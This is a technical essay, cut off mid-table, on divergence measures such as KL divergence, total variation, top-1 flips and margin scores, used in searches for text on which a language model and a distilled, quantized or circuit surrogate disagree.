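# Divergence objectives for finding text on which a language model and its surrogate disagree

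## Surrogate models and the search for disagreement

A surrogate model is used in place of a language model because it is smaller, cheaper or easier to understand. Developers run compact copies of large models to save money, and researchers study simplified versions of a model to learn how the full one works. In either case, the surrogate is useful only to the extent that it behaves like the original, and one way to test this is to search for text on which the two disagree. An automated search starts from some text, changes individual tokens, and keeps the changes that increase the disagreement. The measure of disagreement it tries to maximize is called the divergence objective. There are several possible objectives, and searches that use different ones tend to find different failures.

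A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far (the prefix), the network computes a vector at the last position and takes its dot product with a learned weight vector for each token, which gives each token a score, or logit. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, write the probability of token w after a prefix as proportional to exp(θ_w · X), where X is the last layer's vector and θ_w is the weight vector for w. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. Below, p is the original model's next-token distribution and q is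 the surrogate's.

### The main kinds of surrogate

A distilled model, or student, learns from the outputs of another model, the teacher. Developers train the student until its next-token distributions resemble the teacher's, but they can't count on a closer match. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that large gaps can remain between the two distributions even when the student performs well. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that student and teacher never fully agreed on the top prediction, even in self-distillation, where they share an architecture. For similar reasons, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained benchmark score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded.

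A replacement model keeps most of the original and swaps some parts for more readable ones. The swapped parts are usually the MLP layers, which process the vector at each position separately. The substitutes are often transcoders, networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such models for an 18-layer transformer and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder makes a small error, the next layer takes the result as input, and the errors can compound. Feeding every transcoder the activations of the intact original avoids this, as does replacing one layer at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares these protocols and points out that they would give similar results only if the replacement copied each layer's computation exactly. A search over text would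 naturally use the version that lets errors propagate, since it replaces every layer and runs without the original.

Ameisen and colleagues also build a "local" replacement model, which adds back whatever the transcoders missed on one fixed prompt. Its outputs on that prompt therefore match the original's exactly, so any measure of divergence between them is zero, however poor the transcoders are. The match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

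A circuit is a subset of a model's components hypothesized to perform one task. To run the circuit as its own model, researchers replace the outputs of all the other components, often with activations from a different input. Another kind of surrogate is a compressed copy, which keeps the original architecture but stores the weights at lower precision (quantization) or uses less computation for some step. Any difference from the original is intended to be too small to notice.

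### What an average leaves out

Researchers have mostly judged surrogates by their average behaviour on ordinary text, but a surrogate that does well on average can still disagree with the original model a good deal. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) tested versions of a step inside the attention layers that need less computation, using ten models. In one setting, the copy of Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) only 0.353% above the original's, but its most likely next token differed from the original's in 7.9% of cases.

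Another weakness of agreement rates is that a surrogate can match its target on many tokens simply because they are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) measured agreement on 5 million tokens from a distilled reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The base model, which lacked the reasoning training that the surrogate was supposed to capture, already shared the target's top token 60.8% of the time. The sparsest surrogate reached 86.4%, which is a real gain, but a smaller one than that figure alone suggests.

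Rare failures don't show up in averages. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared each of three published circuits in small models with its full model on a million pairs of inputs. In each pair, one input was run and the other supplied the overwriting activations. They measured KL divergence, an average log ratio between two distributions' probabilities that is zero when the distributions are identical.

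| Circuit's task | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter in a code comment | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Give a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst inputs were ordinary. In the first task, the model completes sentences of the form "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a ring to", and the circuit did worst when the object was a kiss or a necklace. The mean divergences were already high, perhaps partly because the study paired inputs more freely than the original dataset did, so the circuits were not excellent surrogates even on average. The useful result is the gap between the mean and the tail. In the third task, the circuit and the model had the same most likely token in all ten of the worst cases, so a large divergence does not necessarily mean a different answer.

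All of these inputs came from the task's own templates. Friedman and colleagues also tested unfamiliar data, using transformers they trained to match brackets. When they compressed part of a model's attention mechanism to as few as four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions still matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on bracket structures like those in training. On new structures, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified model deviated from it considerably. The models are tiny and the result is from 2023, but the deviation could not be detected from the agreement score on familiar structures.

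Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a typical check of surrogate models in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of AI agents' memory. They traced circuits in four Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, through three operations: Write extracts facts from a conversation; Manage decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact; and Read answers a question from the store. Since they traced the circuits in replacement models built with transcoders, they first compared each replacement with its original on 50 prompts per operation. Top-1 agreement, the share of prompts on which the two models had the same most likely next token, ranged from 97.3% to 98.7% across the four sizes, and mean KL over the top 100 logits ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0026. In the smallest model they detected no causal role for the Write and Read circuits, and they cite its 98.7% agreement to rule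 out bad transcoders as the explanation.

At 150 prompts per model size, 98.7% means 148 matches and two misses. If the prompts were a random sample from a larger population, the true miss rate could still be about 4% at 95% confidence. If both misses fell in the same operation, agreement on that operation would be 96%. The tail of the KL distribution is even harder to estimate. The formula that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive requires 1,049 independent samples for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be, with 95% probability, an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. A comparable bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% probability, requires 31,236.

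The test is narrow, and more samples of the same sort would not fix that. Each prompt ends in a fixed fragment of JSON (a structured data format), and Mao and colleagues compare the models only at the position right after it. In the Manage operation, the next word should be one of four commands. The check does not cover later tokens, other wordings or other kinds of text. The circuits also come only from cases that the model got right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead scores agreement separately on prompts that the model answers correctly and on those it gets wrong, which seems the right approach if the aim is to explain the model, including its mistakes.

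The choice of prompts can affect how often a surrogate matches the original model. In their check, Ameisen and colleagues filtered out "boring" tokens by keeping only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Their best replacement for the 18-layer model matched it on 50% of these prompts. This figure is not directly comparable with that of Mao and colleagues, who used different models and transcoders, but the harder prompts probably account for a fair part of the gap.

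### Searching for the text

Software engineers faced this problem earlier and addressed it with differential testing, which McKeeman proposed in 1998. They give the same input to two programs that should behave alike and look for inputs on which they differ. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) applied the idea to compressed image classifiers. Searching text is difficult because almost all token sequences are junk. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared language models over a very large space of inputs and excluded random sequences as useless for analysis. It also avoided concentrating on the most probable sequences, which tend to be repetitive, and sampled from a band of fairly low perplexity.

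A search usually handles this with a fluency penalty, a term that lowers the score of improbable text. Write x for a text of n tokens, D(x) for the divergence objective and m for a language model that judges fluency. The search tries to maximize

J(x) = D(x) − λ · C(x), with C(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log m(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

C(x) is the text's average cross-entropy under m, which is high when m assigns the tokens low probability, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much fluency counts. The form comes from *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), which used it to search for text that strongly activates a chosen part of a single model, Pythia-12B. Replacing that objective with a comparison of two models leaves the algebra unchanged, but the paper's results are evidence about the search procedure, not about surrogates.

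Each round of the procedure starts with eight texts of 12 tokens each. For each text, the program computes the gradient of J with respect to the tokens to estimate roughly how J would change if a different token stood at each position. It lists the 512 most promising tokens per position and makes 32 variants of each text, each with one token swapped. It then scores all 256 variants exactly, which for a surrogate search means running both models on each, and keeps the best variant under each of eight values of λ. After 300 rounds, it has scored 76,800 candidates.

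Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1 and the current text has D = 0.4 and C = 3.5, so J = 0.05. One swap gives D = 0.9 and C = 4, so J = 0.5. Another gives D = 1.6 but produces a garbled string with C = 13, so J = 0.3. The program keeps the first swap, but without the penalty on C it would have kept the second.

Making the text more fluent weakens the effect that the search is optimizing for. When Thompson and colleagues searched for text after which Pythia would predict "dog", a fairly readable string with a perplexity of 91 gave "dog" a lead of 0.97 logits over the next most likely token. The largest lead, 4.62 logits, came from a string with a perplexity of 18,840. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports the same tradeoff in a search for prompts that reproduce the effect of a given prompt. A fluency penalty removed strange tokens but worsened the match.

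Using gradients here requires access to both models' weights and a shared tokenizer. Without that access, the program can propose edits without gradients to guide them. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes GrIPS, a method that inserts, deletes and substitutes pieces of a starting prompt and needs only the resulting scores. Insertions and deletions also let the search change the prompt's length.

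No version of the loop is exhaustive. Thompson and colleagues report that it often got stuck, so they restarted it from a single surviving text every 30 rounds. Even so, 60 runs on the same neuron ended with maximum activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. A search can therefore prove that the model and its surrogate disagree, but finding no disagreement is only weak evidence that none exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead seeks circuits that provably stay within a set tolerance of the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, a guarantee that a search over token sequences doesn't give.

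### What a usable objective needs

The loop edits one token at a time, so D must change gradually. If D stays at zero until the models disagree outright, most single edits get the same score, and the search can't tell which ones bring the models closer to disagreement. Thompson and colleagues had the same problem with the token "dog", since a token either is or isn't the model's top prediction. They instead maximized the token's lead over the best alternative, which rises gradually and turns positive when the token becomes the top prediction.

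The compute needed for D matters because the search scores so many candidates. Scoring 76,800 texts under two models takes 153,600 forward passes, even when D is computed at a single position. If D needed a 50-token continuation from each model, the same search would take about 7.7 million generation steps.

The hardest requirement to write down is that D should be large only when the disagreement matters. A model's vocabulary contains many tokens that it will almost never produce, so *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which studies quantized models, compares only the top few candidates. Differences in behaviour also vary in importance. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a model with a version fine-tuned to give harmful advice, using 1,000 real user prompts. The difference "shorter answers" applied to 82.6% of prompts, and "unethical, dangerous,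 or harmful" advice to 3.4%. An objective that rewards whatever difference is easiest to produce would probably find differences in answer length rather than harmful advice.

Four families of objective are in use or feasible. Next-token divergence compares the full distributions p and q after a prefix, usually by KL divergence or total variation. The second family measures only whether the most likely token differs between the models, or how close it is to changing. The third compares the models over a continuation of several tokens, where a small early difference can grow or die out. The fourth, reconstruction error, measures the distance between the original's internal activations and the surrogate's reconstructions of them. It can rank surrogates differently from output divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built replacements for Gemma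 3 4B that beat transcoders on output KL but reconstructed the layers markedly worse.

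## Next-token divergence

The simplest objective compares the two models' next-token distributions, p and q, on the same prefix. Each distribution gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the comparison can detect a difference even when both models have the same most likely token. Several formulas can measure this difference, and they rank texts differently, so the choice of formula affects which texts a search finds.

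### Four formulas and one example

Four formulas are common, each a sum over all tokens v in the vocabulary:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) · ln( q(v) / p(v) )

Jensen-Shannon divergence: JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p‖r) + ½ · KL(q‖r), where r = ½ · (p + q)

Total variation: TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

The two KL divergences, Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation are all zero when the distributions are identical. The KL divergences have no upper limit, while Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.693) with natural logarithms and total variation can't exceed 1. KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence are in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. In bits, the upper limit of Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1.

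Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, "yes" and "no". The original gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the surrogate gives them 0.999 and 0.001. Then:

Forward KL = 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.999) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.001) = −0.094 + 0.461 = 0.367 nats

Reverse KL = 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.90) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.10) = 0.1043 − 0.0046 ≈ 0.100 nats

Total variation = ½ · (0.099 + 0.099) = 0.099

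The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.033 nats. "Yes" is the most likely token in both models, so comparing only the top tokens would show no difference.

Forward KL is more than three times reverse KL here because it weights each log ratio by the original's probability. The original produces "no" with probability 0.10 and the surrogate with probability 0.001. Forward KL gives this hundredfold drop a weight of 0.10, while reverse KL gives it a weight of only 0.001. Swapping the two models' distributions would swap the two values. A search that maximizes forward KL therefore tends to find text on which the surrogate has lost something the original might still produce, such as an occasional refusal. A search that maximizes reverse KL tends to find text on which the surrogate adds something the original almost never produces.

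As the surrogate's probability of "no" keeps falling, each further tenfold drop adds about 0.23 nats to forward KL, without limit. Total variation can't rise above 0.100, nor reverse KL above about 0.105, because the surrogate has almost no probability left to take away from "no". At the values in the example, an edit that slightly lowers the surrogate's log-odds of "no" raises forward KL about a hundred times as fast as it raises total variation. Once the surrogate gives a token very little probability, total variation is therefore little help to a search that improves text one edit at a time, because edits that lower the probability further barely change it.

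The bounded measures are easier to interpret. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg et al., 2026) uses total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare quantized models with their originals, because mismatches on improbable tokens can dominate KL. A total variation of 0.25 means that 25% of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, so a small KL guarantees a small total variation, but the converse is false. In the example, total variation is only 0.099, although the KL of 0.367 would allow it to be as high as 0.43.

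None of these measures gives much weight to rare behaviour. If the original produces some token one time in a thousand and the surrogate one time in a billion, forward KL is only 0.013 nats and total variation 0.001. To get a high score from that difference, the search would first have to find text that makes the token more likely in the original.

### Which position to score

A single pass through each model gives its next-token distribution after every token, so a text of n tokens gives n pairs of distributions. The divergence between the two distributions after token i is dᵢ. The search objective must be a single number, so it can be the last value dₙ, the mean of all n values, or the largest.

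Comparing the models only at the last position suits a prompt that ends where the answer begins. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to cut GPT-2 small down to circuits, measures KL only at the position of the prediction. Qamar and colleagues likewise compare their models only at the end of each question. A search can keep final words such as "Answer:" fixed and edit the text before them, but it then misses any disagreement earlier in the text.

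Taking the mean makes more sense for a surrogate that should copy the original model on running text. This mean differs from a KL divergence over generated continuations because the search, rather than either model, chooses the tokens.

KL has no upper limit, so one position can supply most of a text's mean KL. Suppose two texts have 100 tokens each. In the first, KL is 0.01 nats at 99 positions and 14.64 nats at the remaining one, which is the largest value that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. The mean is 0.156 nats, and 94% of it comes from that one position. In the second text, KL is 0.15 nats everywhere. The search would rank the first text slightly higher, although the surrogate departs sharply from the original there only once. That ranking might suit someone looking for rare, severe failures, but not someone looking for a topic or style that the surrogate handles badly throughout.

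Maximizing the largest divergence is designed to find a single position where the models disagree strongly. Each next-token distribution depends only on earlier tokens, so cutting the text off after the position with the largest divergence leaves that divergence unchanged. If the length of the text can vary, maximizing the largest divergence is therefore equivalent to maximizing the last one. If the length is fixed, edits after that position change only the fluency penalty, unless they create a position with an even larger divergence.

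One way to keep a single position from dominating the mean is to cap each dᵢ at a constant c. With a cap of 1 nat, the mean for the first text above drops to 0.020 and the mean for the second stays at 0.15, so the search now ranks the second clearly higher. However, an edit that raises dᵢ from 2 nats to 10 no longer changes the score. A cap that is too low would hide the difference between a moderate failure and an extreme one.

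Another option is to set a floor under the probabilities. KL is infinite if q is zero for a token with nonzero probability under p. In theory q is never exactly zero, because it is computed from exponentials, but a computer can round a tiny value to zero. *Insurance portfolio simulation with a quantum circuit* (2026), from a different field, uses a clipped KL in which no probability inside the logarithm can be lower than 0.000001. The log ratio is then at most ln(1,000,000), so the divergence at any position is at most 13.8 nats. The floor also removes any difference between two probabilities that are both below it. This is harmless for one token, but in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, those below the floor could together hold up to 15% of the probability.

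### What counts as a large value

A forward KL of d nats means that a next token sampled from the original model is on average (geometric mean) e^d times as probable under the original as under the surrogate. This factor is 1.01 at 0.01 nats, 1.44 at 0.367 nats, and 148 at 5 nats.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart many pairs of real models are, using 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large training corpus. It computes the log-probability that each model assigns to each whole text, then estimates the KL divergence between two models from how much the difference in their log-probabilities varies from text to text.

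| Pair of models | Median KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, early in training | 0.067 |
| Same model trained with different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Different sizes in the same family | 0.48 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
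| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 |

For comparison, the texts have an entropy of about 0.71 bits per byte. The figure for random seeds, 0.12, is perhaps the most useful reference point, since a surrogate that scored lower would be closer to its original than a second copy trained from scratch.

However, the absolute values don't carry over to single positions. English tokens average roughly four bytes, so 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit quantization would mean about 1.2 nats per token. Qamar and colleagues measured next-token distributions directly and reported a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.002 bits for an 8-bit copy of Teuken-7B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When two distributions are close, KL is about four times Jensen-Shannon divergence, so this is around 0.006 nats, about 200 times smaller than 1.2 nats. The models, texts and quantization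 software all differ, but the method of estimation probably accounts for much of the gap. If a quantized copy is slightly worse on every token of some texts, its total shortfall on those texts grows with their length, and the estimate uses the square of that shortfall, which grows faster.

The scale also describes only ordinary text. When comparing training checkpoints, Kishino and colleagues removed the 300 texts whose log-probabilities jumped most between checkpoints. The most extreme was a meaningless string that repeated a few digits and letters. Removing such texts makes sense for describing typical behaviour, but a search with a weak fluency penalty would probably find text of that kind.

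The same quantization method can change next-token probabilities much more in one model than in another. In Qamar and colleagues' tests on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, a uniform 4-bit format gave an average total variation of 0.030 for Mistral-7B, 0.215 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.560 for Teuken-7B. A mixed format, which keeps more bits for the sensitive parts of the network, gave 0.009, 0.052 and 0.136 for the same three models, in the same order. No single threshold would suit all three. It seems more sensible to first measure the divergence between each model and its surrogate on a sample of ordinary text, and to call the divergence of a search result large if it is well above the top percentiles of that sample.

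Even a very large next-token divergence may not affect the answer. Uniform 4-bit quantization moved an average of 56% of Teuken's next-token probability to other tokens, but accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%. Qamar and colleagues also prove that grouping tokens into answers can never increase total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the original model puts most of its probability on "Yes" and the surrogate on "yes", the divergence over tokens is large, but merging the two spellings may reduce it to nearly zero. A search for different answers, not just different spellings, could therefore compute the divergence after grouping.

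Very small KL values can be mostly rounding error. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount δ, their KL is usually on the order of δ², but the standard formulas compute it by adding much larger terms that nearly cancel. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) tested PyTorch's KL functions against exact values. Among formulas for standard one-variable distributions, over 85% of results were off by at least 1% when the true KL was near 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, or near 10⁻³ in 16-bit. At still smaller values, about 30% of the 32-bit results were negative, which is impossible for a true KL.

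The 16-bit threshold lies within the range of mean KLs that Mao and colleagues found for their replacement models. A search that starts from text on which a surrogate is this close could select its first edits partly on rounding noise. The problem fades as the divergence grows: when KL was between 0.1 and 1, only 0.1% of the 32-bit results were off by 1% or more. Higher precision in the last step isn't always enough, because the probabilities that go into it already contain rounding errors. Yang and colleagues instead compute KL directly from the logits. With w(v) = ln( p(v) / q(v) ), their formula is

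KL(p‖q) = Σ q(v) · [ w(v) · e^w(v) − (e^w(v) − 1) ]

The added terms sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the total is still the ordinary forward KL, but now no token's term can be negative. Each term therefore measures its token's contribution to the divergence. In the example above, "no" contributes 0.362 of the 0.367 nats.

### The worst of a million pairs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reported the forward KL divergence, from the full model to the circuit, for three circuits. They sampled inputs at random and did not optimize the text. Two of the circuits come from GPT-2 small, one for naming who receives an object and the other for giving a later year. The third, for naming the next parameter in a code comment (a docstring), comes from a four-layer attention-only model.

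Each score depends on a clean input, which is the text to complete, and a corrupted input, which supplies the signals for every connection outside the circuit. The corrupted input follows the same template with different details. For each task, the study drew 1,000 inputs of each kind and scored all one million pairs. The circuits' discoverers would not have used many of these pairs, such as a clean sentence about a kiss in a restaurant with a corrupted one about a drink in a garden. In a second experiment, the two inputs matched as in the original datasets, so in the receiver task they had the same object and place.

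| Task | Mean KL, any pairing | Maximum, any pairing | Mean KL, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver of an object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Next parameter | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matching makes all three circuits look much better on average, but it improves the worst cases less. In the receiver task, the mean fell by almost 90% and the maximum by only 40%. The maximum was about three times the mean with free pairing and 15 times with matched pairs. The average is therefore an even poorer guide to the worst case with matched pairs, which are the fairer condition.

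The type of failure also changed. With free pairing, the worst result came from a sentence in which Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". Among the worst matched pairs, the circuit often repeated the giver's name with high confidence, such as predicting "Jacob" for a sentence in which Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen.

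To explain the poor results for kisses and necklaces, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But in four of the ten worst pairs, including the worst, the object in the clean sentence is a basketball, one of only eight objects in the dataset.

The choice of corrupted input explains part of the divergence. In the receiver task, five of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted sentence, in which Daniel gives someone a drink. In the parameter task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", which wasn't a parameter of the clean function, so information had leaked in from the corrupted run.

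If a search for text on which a circuit fails can choose both the clean and the corrupted input, it may find corrupted inputs that leak and reveal little about the clean text. Averaging the divergence over many corrupted inputs would better isolate failures that the clean text causes, but it multiplies the compute needed for each score. Distilled students and replacement models that run on their own don't have this problem because they need no second input.

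The worst cases in the year task have a simpler explanation. Their KL is large partly because the prompt allows few correct answers. If a war lasted from 1694 to 16-something, only five endings are possible, 95 to 99. When the corrupted year ends in 01, 98 endings are possible. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit evenly over the 98, KL would be ln(98/5), or 2.98 nats, somewhat over half of the observed 5.31. The most likely ending did not change in this case, but among the worst matched pairs it changed from 30 to 21 for a prompt with the year 1520, where KL was only 0.60. Both endings are valid after 1520.

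The maximum divergence in a random sample depends on the sample's size, which is why the study's bound on percentiles is useful. The bound uses n independent samples, sorted by divergence from low to high. The upper bound on the true P-th percentile, with P written as a fraction, is the value at position (P + ε) · n, rounded up, where ε is a small margin. This value is too low only if at least that many samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability P, so the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of failure.

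The simplest case calculated uses 59 samples to bound the 95th percentile, with ε = 0.04. Position 0.99 · 59 rounds up to 59, so the bound is the largest value in the sample. It fails only if all 59 samples fall below the 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A tighter bound on the same percentile, with ε = 0.01, requires 1,282 samples for the same 95% confidence. The exact calculation matters more for rarer failures. For the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence, it requires 31,236 samples, while Hoeffding's inequality, a common approximation, would require 13.8 million.

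The million freely paired scores aren't a million independent samples, because each clean input appears in a thousand of them. If they count as only 1,000 samples, which the study calls an underestimate, the bound on the 99th percentile (with ε = 0.005) holds with 93% confidence. In the matched experiment, the study drew the million pairs independently, so those percentiles are much more reliable. No such bound applies to text optimized by a search, which can show that a bad text exists but not how often the surrogate would receive one like it.

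### Other tests of the worst case

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) question whether extreme scores always indicate a bad surrogate. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they argue that the wide variation in circuits' scores from one sample to the next is largely harmless. They report numerical problems with KL and instead score a circuit by how far a ratio is from 1. The ratio is the change in the circuit's preference for the right tokens between the corrupted and the clean input, divided by the same change for the model.

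The ratio can become very large when the model's own change is small. Suppose the model's preference changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.40. The score is 0.2, which is fairly good. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.11, the gap is still 0.10 but the score is 10. A search that maximized this score would tend to find prompts on which the model does almost nothing. *MechRL* also rescales its KL, by the value for a circuit with every connection cut, so a search that used its score could have the same problem on prompts where cutting everything changes little. Plain KL has no denominator, so this problem doesn't account for the results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, whose circuits often predicted the wrong word.

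Wu and colleagues also found that a model can use different circuits for the same task when the wording changes. They computed a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and the circuits of one group shared almost no connections with those of the other. A search that can use prompts outside the template on which researchers found a circuit will probably find large divergences quickly. These divergences would show that the circuit is specific to its template, which may be worth knowing, but not that it fails to do what its discoverers claimed.

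Other worst-case methods vary something other than the text. The guarantee in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* holds for one fixed set of substituted activations and limits the distance between the two outputs, not their KL. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead searches over the substitutions. It splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces and identifies the few that the model needs for each input. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or in part, should then not change the output much. An earlier version of the method tested this with random combinations. The 2026 version trains against combinations that an optimizer picks to change the output the most, because a decomposition can pass many random tests and still fail on a combination they didn't include.

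## Changes in the most likely token

Many applications use greedy decoding, which always appends the most likely next token to the text. Under greedy decoding, two models with different probabilities produce identical text if they have the same most likely token at every step. A top-1 flip is a position where the most likely token under p differs from the most likely token under q. Divergence can be large without a top-1 flip, as with the later-year circuit.

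Researchers who compress models have counted flips on fixed text for some years. In *Divergent Token Metrics*, Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 models continue a prompt greedily, gave the same continuation to compressed copies, and counted the positions where a copy's most likely token differed. The count takes a single pass through the copy. It can detect changes that perplexity misses, because when two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny change in either can change which token is most likely. Deiseroth and colleagues prove that two sets of logits can have almost the same perplexity on a text and still differ in their most likely token at every position.

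### Top-1 flips and answer flips

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use "flip" for a different event, in which the answer to a question changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the two models. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised their totals by 19% to 43%, depending on the benchmark.

Either kind of flip can occur without the other. If the original's most likely token is "Yes" and the surrogate's is "yes", this is a top-1 flip, but the answer is the same. On some multiple-choice tests, the evaluation program compares the probabilities of whole answers, each several tokens long. The preferred answer can then change even if the most likely token is the same at every position.

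The study compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models from 2023 with quantized copies in six formats. In its main comparison, over seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one format, which stores weights in 8 bits and keeps activations at 16, had negligible flips. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, 12% to 30% of answers flipped in one family of 8-bit and 4-bit copies.

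Accuracy can stay level only if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This balance seems odd because a four-choice question has three wrong options and one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit format changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

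Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, 30 right answers become wrong and about 53 wrong answers change. If a third of the 53 change to the correct option, 18 wrong answers become right. In total, 48 answers (4.8%) flip between right and wrong, but accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points. In practice, usually more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, which brings gains and losses even closer together.

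Copies with a higher KL also had more answer flips. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 0.981, where 1 means identical order. *Displacement Is Not Direction* extended the comparison to coding, tool use and other tasks. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlation between KL and the number of changed answers was 0.94 for a Qwen model and 0.55 for the coding model Devstral. KL did not indicate whether the changes were improvements.

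Each data point in these correlations is one model's average over many questions. A search compares texts for a single pair of models, so a correlation across models doesn't establish that the text with the highest KL is the one on which the answer changes.

### A score that rises before the flip

If a flip scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the score can't guide a search towards a flip, because it stays at 0 when an edit only brings one closer. Thompson and colleagues avoided this problem with the token "dog". The score also can't rise after the search finds a flip, so it doesn't reward clearer disagreement.

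Some evidence comes from searches run on image classifiers. DFLARE, introduced in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, starts from an image on which an original and a compressed classifier agree, and alters it step by step until their top labels differ. Its score rewards a larger difference between the two models' outputs, as well as outputs unlike those it has already produced. On 21 pairs of models it always succeeded, with an average of 25 queries. An earlier method, DiffChaser, favours images on which a model is undecided between labels and does not compare the two models. It needed more than 3,600 queries on average, and its success rate fell to about 20% on ImageNet.

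DiffChaser also tests many images in each round, so the choice of score explains only part of that gap. The work dates from 2021, and a program can alter an image in much smaller steps than a text. Still, the comparison supports scoring the difference between the models, not just the uncertainty of either one.

For language models, a graded score can use margins. A model's margin is the difference in log-probability between its first and second choices. Let a be the original's most likely token, and define

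M = ln p(a) − max ln p(v), over all tokens v other than a

S = max ln q(v) − ln q(a), over all tokens v other than a

D = min(M, S)

M is the original's margin for its own first choice, a. S measures how strongly the surrogate prefers some other token to a, and it is negative while the surrogate still ranks a first. Apart from exact ties, D is positive when there is a flip and negative when there isn't. Before a flip, D equals S, so it rises as the surrogate's preference for a weakens. After a flip, D rises only when the smaller of the two margins does, so it is large only when both models are confident in different tokens. This score is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published method, and how well it works in a real search is an open question.

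Three cases, each with two possible tokens, show how the scores differ. Case B is the "yes" and "no" example from the discussion of next-token divergence.

| Case | p | q | KL (nats) | Total variation | Top-1 flip | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0008 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.04 |
| B | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.999, 0.001) | 0.367 | 0.099 | No | −6.91 |
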